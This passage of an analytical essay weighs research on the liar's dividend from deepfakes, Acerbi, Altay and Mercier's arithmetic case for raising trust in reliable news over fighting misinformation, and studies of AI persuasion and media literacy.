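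### Learning from warnings and learning from fakes

Blaming the liar's dividend on alarm requires knowing whether warnings or actual deepfakes made people suspicious. Ternovski and colleagues' first experiment separates the two most clearly, because some participants saw a deepfake without a warning and others saw a real video with one. Only the warning made people more suspicious of the video. That makes sense, because people who don't recognise a deepfake can't learn from it that deepfakes exist.

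*Don't Panic (Yet)* describes a small experiment in Germany in which Weikmann and colleagues tested the effect of seeing a deepfake. People who had seen one found all types of media less credible, even once they knew that the video was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real media from fake. Simon and Altay point out that each person saw only one short deepfake and that the researchers did not follow up, so the drop may have been momentary.

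Weikmann and colleagues told their participants about the deception, which may have caused some of the distrust. Comparing their result with Ternovski's therefore does not show that fakes do as much damage as warnings. In ordinary life, too, people often learn from a journalist or fact-checker that they have seen a deepfake. The news report then works as a warning, but it exists only because someone made the fake.

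The other experiments don't settle the question. Tulin and colleagues showed people a fake while explaining how to make one. Schiff and colleagues and the Würzburg team varied only the politician's response, not participants' existing awareness of deepfakes.

None of these researchers tested whether warnings about deepfakes help politicians dismiss real scandals as fake. To do that, they could warn half of their participants about deepfakes, show everyone a genuine scandal, and have the politician stay silent, deny it plainly or call it a deepfake. If the deepfake claim helped the politician more among participants who had seen the warning, the warning would have contributed to the liar's dividend. For now, that link is an inference from separate experiments.

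### How much AI adds to an ordinary lie

Simon and Altay accept that the risk of a liar's dividend "is real", but they think AI gives liars only a marginal advantage, if any. Politicians have always used whatever excuse was available, and whether it works depends mostly on how far people already trust the person making it. Investigators can still compare a disputed picture with other footage and eyewitness accounts. Simon and Altay add that no systematic research has shown the "it's just AI" defence changing major political narratives.

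The experiments mostly support them so far. The clearest gains came from denying written reports, which people could do long before AI, and a plain denial did about as well. But the video evidence dates from early 2024 or earlier, when AI-made political video was much less common in American campaigns than in 2026.

This view also limits the harm Altay can attribute to alarm. If AI adds little to an ordinary denial, warnings about AI can't add much either. Perhaps for that reason, *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) doesn't include the liar's dividend among the harms of alarm. If the dividend turns out to be large, deepfakes are more dangerous than Simon and Altay allow, because the possibility of making them protects liars even when no fake persuades anyone.

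Altay could reply that alarming coverage, rather than the technology, made people suspicious. That was plausible in 2020. Ternovski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 4.1% of participants had seen a famous deepfake of Barack Obama. Their own rough search of five popular American news sites returned 11,700 articles about deepfakes, most containing words such as "threat" or "danger". This explanation is less plausible after the 2026 midterms, when campaigns paid to show voters AI-generated ads, so toning down the coverage would now prevent less of the suspicion.

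Suspicion is also useful, because some politicians who say "that's a deepfake" are telling the truth. Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) found, in an experiment with 2,085 participants, that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations while text-only fakes did not. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes a study in which fact-checks did not undo all the damage. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports other research in which deepfakes were no more deceptive than false headlines or audio, though more than 40% of the Americans sampled believed in scandals that never happened. People who had never heard of deepfakes would be easier to fool with one, and a politician targeted by one would find it harder to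 convince them it was fake.

The practical question is whether people can learn about deepfakes without coming to doubt everything. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes, so Ternovski's bare warning may be an unusually poor way to teach. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues report some evidence that fact-checking a denial can eliminate the liar's dividend, but they concede that raising awareness of deepfakes can increase distrust.

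The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology still wants platforms to raise public awareness. He also wants campaigns to put digital marks on their authentic videos so that voters can tell which ones come from them. Such marks would help a candidate disown a fake, but they would do less to stop a candidate from disowning a genuine recording, because a bystander's phone video of a scandal would also lack the campaign's mark.

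## The case for putting trust in reliable news first

People who issue warnings and fact-checks want to lower belief in false news. Altay would put more effort into getting people to accept more of the reliable news they already see. In 2023 he said in PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* that people "are often too stubborn and fail to trust reliable sources enough". He made the main argument for this priority, an arithmetical one, with Alberto Acerbi and Hugo Mercier in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*.

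### The arithmetic

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier give the news that people see and believe a single score. They take the share of all items that are reliable and accepted, subtract the share that are misinformation and accepted, and multiply by 100:

score = 100 × [(1 − m) × r − m × b]

Here m is the share of news that is misinformation, r is the share of reliable items that people accept, and b is the share of misinformation that they accept. The three researchers set m at 5%. They took values of 60% for r and 30% for b from experiments in which people judge headlines. These values give a score of 55.5.

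If some perfect campaign made people reject all misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5. Each extra percentage point of acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95. So raising acceptance from 60% to a little under 62% does as much good as ending belief in misinformation altogether. The result depends heavily on how much of the news is false:

| Share of news that is false | Gain from ending belief in misinformation | Gain from one more point of acceptance of reliable news | Rise in acceptance needed to match |
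|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.90 | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 15.0 | 0.50 | 30 points |

When half the items are false, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise from 60% to 90% to match the perfect campaign. An experiment that shows people equal numbers of true and false headlines resembles the last row, so an intervention that does very well in the experiment may do little good in ordinary life.

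Acerbi and colleagues ran the model as a simulation of 1,000 people and got a slightly stronger result, in which raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point did as much good as ending belief in misinformation. The argument holds with either result, and the difference probably comes from how they set each person's acceptance rate. They drew the rates at random around a chosen average and allowed none below zero. When the average is set at zero, every draw is zero or higher, so people still accept about 8% of misinformation.

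By the same formula, when 5% of news is misinformation, a warning that lowers acceptance of reliable news by one point must lower acceptance of false news by more than 19 points to raise the score. In the American part of the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, fact-checks lowered ratings of false statements about three times as much as ratings of true ones. If acceptance fell in the same proportion, which is a rough assumption, those fact-checks would raise the score only where at least 24% of the news was false.

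Misinformation might also do damage that the basic model leaves out, so Acerbi and colleagues extended it in two ways. First, they made each falsehood a person accepts reduce that person's acceptance of reliable news, and made each reliable item do the reverse. Even when the first effect was 100 times as strong as the second, raising acceptance of reliable news by one point did more good than ending belief in misinformation. Second, they let misinformation become more common as people accept it, as could happen through sharing and recommendation algorithms. Misinformation became common only when this feedback was 100 times stronger for false items than for reliable ones.

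A more serious problem is that the score gives every item the same weight. Believing a true report about a football transfer adds as much as believing a false story about a vaccine takes away. Acerbi and colleagues reply that for each false item there could be a reliable one that counters it, so if a falsehood is very harmful, its correction is very valuable. That only helps if the person who saw the falsehood also sees the correction, and most reliable news doesn't correct a falsehood.

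The model also doesn't account for how hard it would be to produce a rise of one or two points across nearly all the news that people read, a task Acerbi and colleagues call "daunting". Their claim is about where to put additional effort. They don't want existing work against misinformation dismantled, since it may be part of the reason misinformation is rare.

### Do people doubt too much?

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis supports the idea that there is more to gain from increasing belief in true news, though they found only a small lean towards doubt, of 0.32 standard deviations. Where they had data on individuals, 59% of participants leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

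Participants leaned substantially towards doubt when headlines disagreed with their politics, but showed no clear lean towards doubt when headlines agreed. They told true from false about equally well in both cases. If people mainly reject news they don't like, a general appeal to trust the news may not address the problem.

The finding also depends on which false stories researchers choose. Most used claims that fact-checkers had already marked as false, which may be easier to spot than typical dubious material. In three papers, with 10,170 participants in total, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had people rate them soon afterwards. These participants leaned towards believing the headlines and were worse at telling true from false than those in the other studies. This method is closer to how people encounter news, so the results are hard to dismiss,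 though all three papers come from the United States. Across the meta-analysis, only 6% of participants lived in Asia and 2% in Africa.

### Attempts to raise trust

By 2022 there were a few promising results. Acerbi and colleagues cite experiments in which a box explaining who had reported a story, and why, made the story and the outlet seem more credible. In another, fact-checks raised trust in the media when accompanied by opinion pieces defending journalism. Labels rating the reliability of news sources did less well, improving the news diets of the 10% of people whose diets were worst but often having no effect on everyone else.

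Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes later tested media literacy tips. The title of their 2024 paper states the result: *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media*. A separate experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium, *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, compared messages about spotting fake news, messages about finding reliable news, and a mixture of the two. All three made people more resistant to misinformation, and none lowered trust in accurate news. The mixture did particularly well. This mildly supports talking about reliable news, but it also shows that messages about fake news do not always do the harm Altay expects.

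*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment that was closer to everyday news use than reading tips in a survey. In March 2024, the researchers asked Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany to follow two accounts for two weeks and turn on notifications. They randomly assigned participants either news accounts, such as France Info or the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, or accounts about subjects like cooking, cinema or art. Participants uploaded screenshots to show that they had followed the accounts, and 3,395 people completed both surveys.

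Trust in the news rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, compared with the control group. People also learned a little more about current affairs, and the gap between their belief in true stories and false ones grew by about 0.06 standard deviations. The gap grew because people believed more true stories, as their belief in false ones did not fall.

These effects are small, as Altay and colleagues say, but following two more accounts is a tiny change when many people follow hundreds, and the researchers forced nobody to read anything. Some of the gain in trust could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped for, though this is less of a worry for the quiz answers. People who followed the accounts without switching on notifications showed no significant gains. Notifications may have caused most of the gains, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so the people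 who switched them on may have been keener to begin with.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment yet. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment: A Replication in France and Germany* (2025), by the same three researchers, repeats an earlier survey study of people's usual news habits. It also had 3,395 participants in the same two countries, so it probably draws on the same people.

A campaign would need a cheaper way of reaching people than paying them to follow accounts. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, showed factual Instagram ads to people who don't follow the news, whom a newspaper's own account would probably never reach. Across 48 field tests on subjects including climate change, COVID-19 vaccines and election integrity, they report that beliefs became more accurate. The tests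 were quasi-experiments, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomised trial.

None of these teams compared its intervention with an equally expensive campaign against misinformation, so Altay's case for putting trust first still depends on the arithmetic and on evidence that small gains in trust are possible.

### Symptom or cause

The strongest opposition comes from psychologists who think Altay underestimates the effects of misinformation. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker and colleagues (2025) argue that misinformation, when defined reasonably broadly, is more common than he says, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour.

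In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) concede that misinformation shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism. But they argue that this does not show that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, mistrust and polarization lead some people both to look for anti-vaccine stories and to refuse vaccines, so removing the stories would leave most of the refusal in place.

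Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues anticipated this reply in an earlier comment, *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*. They argue that a symptom can have its own effects and can worsen the illness. For example, someone who distrusts institutions may believe a false story about them and then distrust them more. They compare this to lighting a fire with a match, which causes the fire even though the fire also needs oxygen. Similarly, a vaccine rumour may influence only people who already distrust science and still be the reason that some of them stay unvaccinated.

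They also cite evidence that prior attitudes cannot easily explain. The position of cable channels varies more or less at random between American localities, which let researchers separate the effect of watching a channel from the kind of person who chooses to watch it. The researchers found that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If that result holds, the firm version of the symptom view is wrong in at least one important case. That case concerns television, where Altay himself says researchers know little.

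Several of the same psychologists answered Altay and Mercier directly in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026). They say researchers should also count indirect effects, including the way misinformation worsens the social problems that make people receptive to it. This seems the more plausible position, though it leaves open how large the indirect effects are. *Misinformed about misinformation* sensibly proposes studying when and how misinformation affects society instead of whether it does.

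The symptom view is also a problem for Altay's remedy. If distrust results from inequality, polarization or bad government, then following a news account on Instagram treats a symptom too. The field experiment shows that trust can rise a little without any change in those conditions, but it doesn't show that people who refuse vaccines or reject election results would become more trusting.

The two camps can still work together. According to Altay's *Curriculum Vitae*, he and Stephan Lewandowsky, who signed both replies by Tay and colleagues, helped write a 2026 European Union report, *Fractured Reality*. Its subtitle is *How Democracy Can Win the Global Struggle over the Information Space*, so Altay evidently accepts that such a struggle exists.

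### Misleading stories from reliable outlets

Much of the disagreement about how common misinformation is comes from differences in what people count as misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues classify news by its source, counting everything from a usually accurate outlet as reliable and everything from an outlet known for false, deceptive or hyperpartisan stories as misinformation. Tay and colleagues object that this misses slanted or selective use of true facts. It also misses false ideas that reach people who never saw the original story, sometimes through news organisations that would never cite the outlet that published it.

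Vaccine coverage is the best example. Researchers writing in Scientific American describe their study of misleading stories about rare deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, many of them from reputable outlets including the Chicago Tribune. They found that these stories contributed nearly 50 times as much to Americans' vaccine hesitancy as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. In an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says it is unhelpful to call the Tribune story misinformation, because the word then covers almost anything.

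The score is flawed because it counts a Tribune story as reliable, and so rises, even when a reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 5% of stories from reliable outlets mislead their readers. A one-point rise in acceptance of those outlets' stories then adds about 0.86 to the score instead of 0.95. This barely weakens Altay's argument if each misleading story simply cancels out one accurate story. But if a misleading story does 19 times as much harm as an accurate story does good, the gain disappears. Nobody has measured that ratio. The vaccine study's figure of 50 can't be used here because it compares misleading stories with flagged falsehoods.

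Some misinformation may not aim to persuade anyone. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that misinformation now also works by spreading uncertainty and distrust, so that people lose any shared standard of truth. Researchers who look only for false beliefs would miss this damage. In Altay's terms, it would show up as people rejecting reliable news, the outcome he most wants to prevent. He and his critics disagree about how much of that rejection to blame on misinformation and how much on alarm about it.

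### When AI does the persuading

Altay's premise that misinformation has small effects relies on studies of political ads and headlines, which people can ignore. A chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, and recent work suggests that this makes a large difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They measured persuasion in general, so the result is weak evidence of how much false material people encounter, but it is evidence against the idea that people are too stubborn to persuade. Altay had reason to expect this, because he had published a 2021 paper reporting that a chatbot made people more favourable to COVID-19 vaccines.

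Costello and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for and against conspiracy theories and found that it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Of the recent results, this is the most damaging to the premise because it directly concerns false beliefs.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives Altay more support. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, but a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

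The premise still looks reasonable for false stories that people scroll past and for influence slipped into conversations about other things, but weak for a long, open argument with a capable AI. How much that matters depends on how many people have such arguments with a system that is pushing something false, which counts of viral deepfakes or visits to unreliable websites don't measure. Anyone who wants to defend reliable news can also use AI to argue for it.

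### When trust is deserved

More trust is only an improvement if the news deserves it. Altay grants that distrust is often justified, and Tay and colleagues point out that some politicians, scientists, companies and media outlets have behaved badly enough to earn it. In December 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review disputed that trust is a good measure of journalism's quality. An outlet can win trust by telling its audience what they want to hear, and lose it by publishing a true story they dislike.

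Some evidence suggests that people's trust roughly follows quality. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's ratings of news outlets correlated strongly with those of fact-checkers. Altay and colleagues note that people still trusted mainstream outlets much less than fact-checkers did. On this evidence, people in these places mostly rank outlets correctly but trust mainstream ones too little, which is when Altay's advice makes most sense.

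Putting trust in reliable news first may be bad advice in other countries. The field experiment used popular outlets that the researchers picked for being reliable and nonpartisan, in two countries with strong public broadcasters. Altay and colleagues acknowledge that such outlets may be scarce in some countries and on some platforms. A campaign for trust in the news would help the government in countries where it owns most of the press. *Towards the study of world misinformation* warns against drawing global conclusions from online studies in a few wealthy countries, and nearly all the evidence for this priority comes from such studies.

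One way around the problem is to teach people to check which outlets deserve trust, without telling them to trust more or less overall. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested this with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about the outlet behind it. Others learned to search for evidence on a particular claim. Both methods improved discernment slightly, though not all of the gains were distinguishable from zero.
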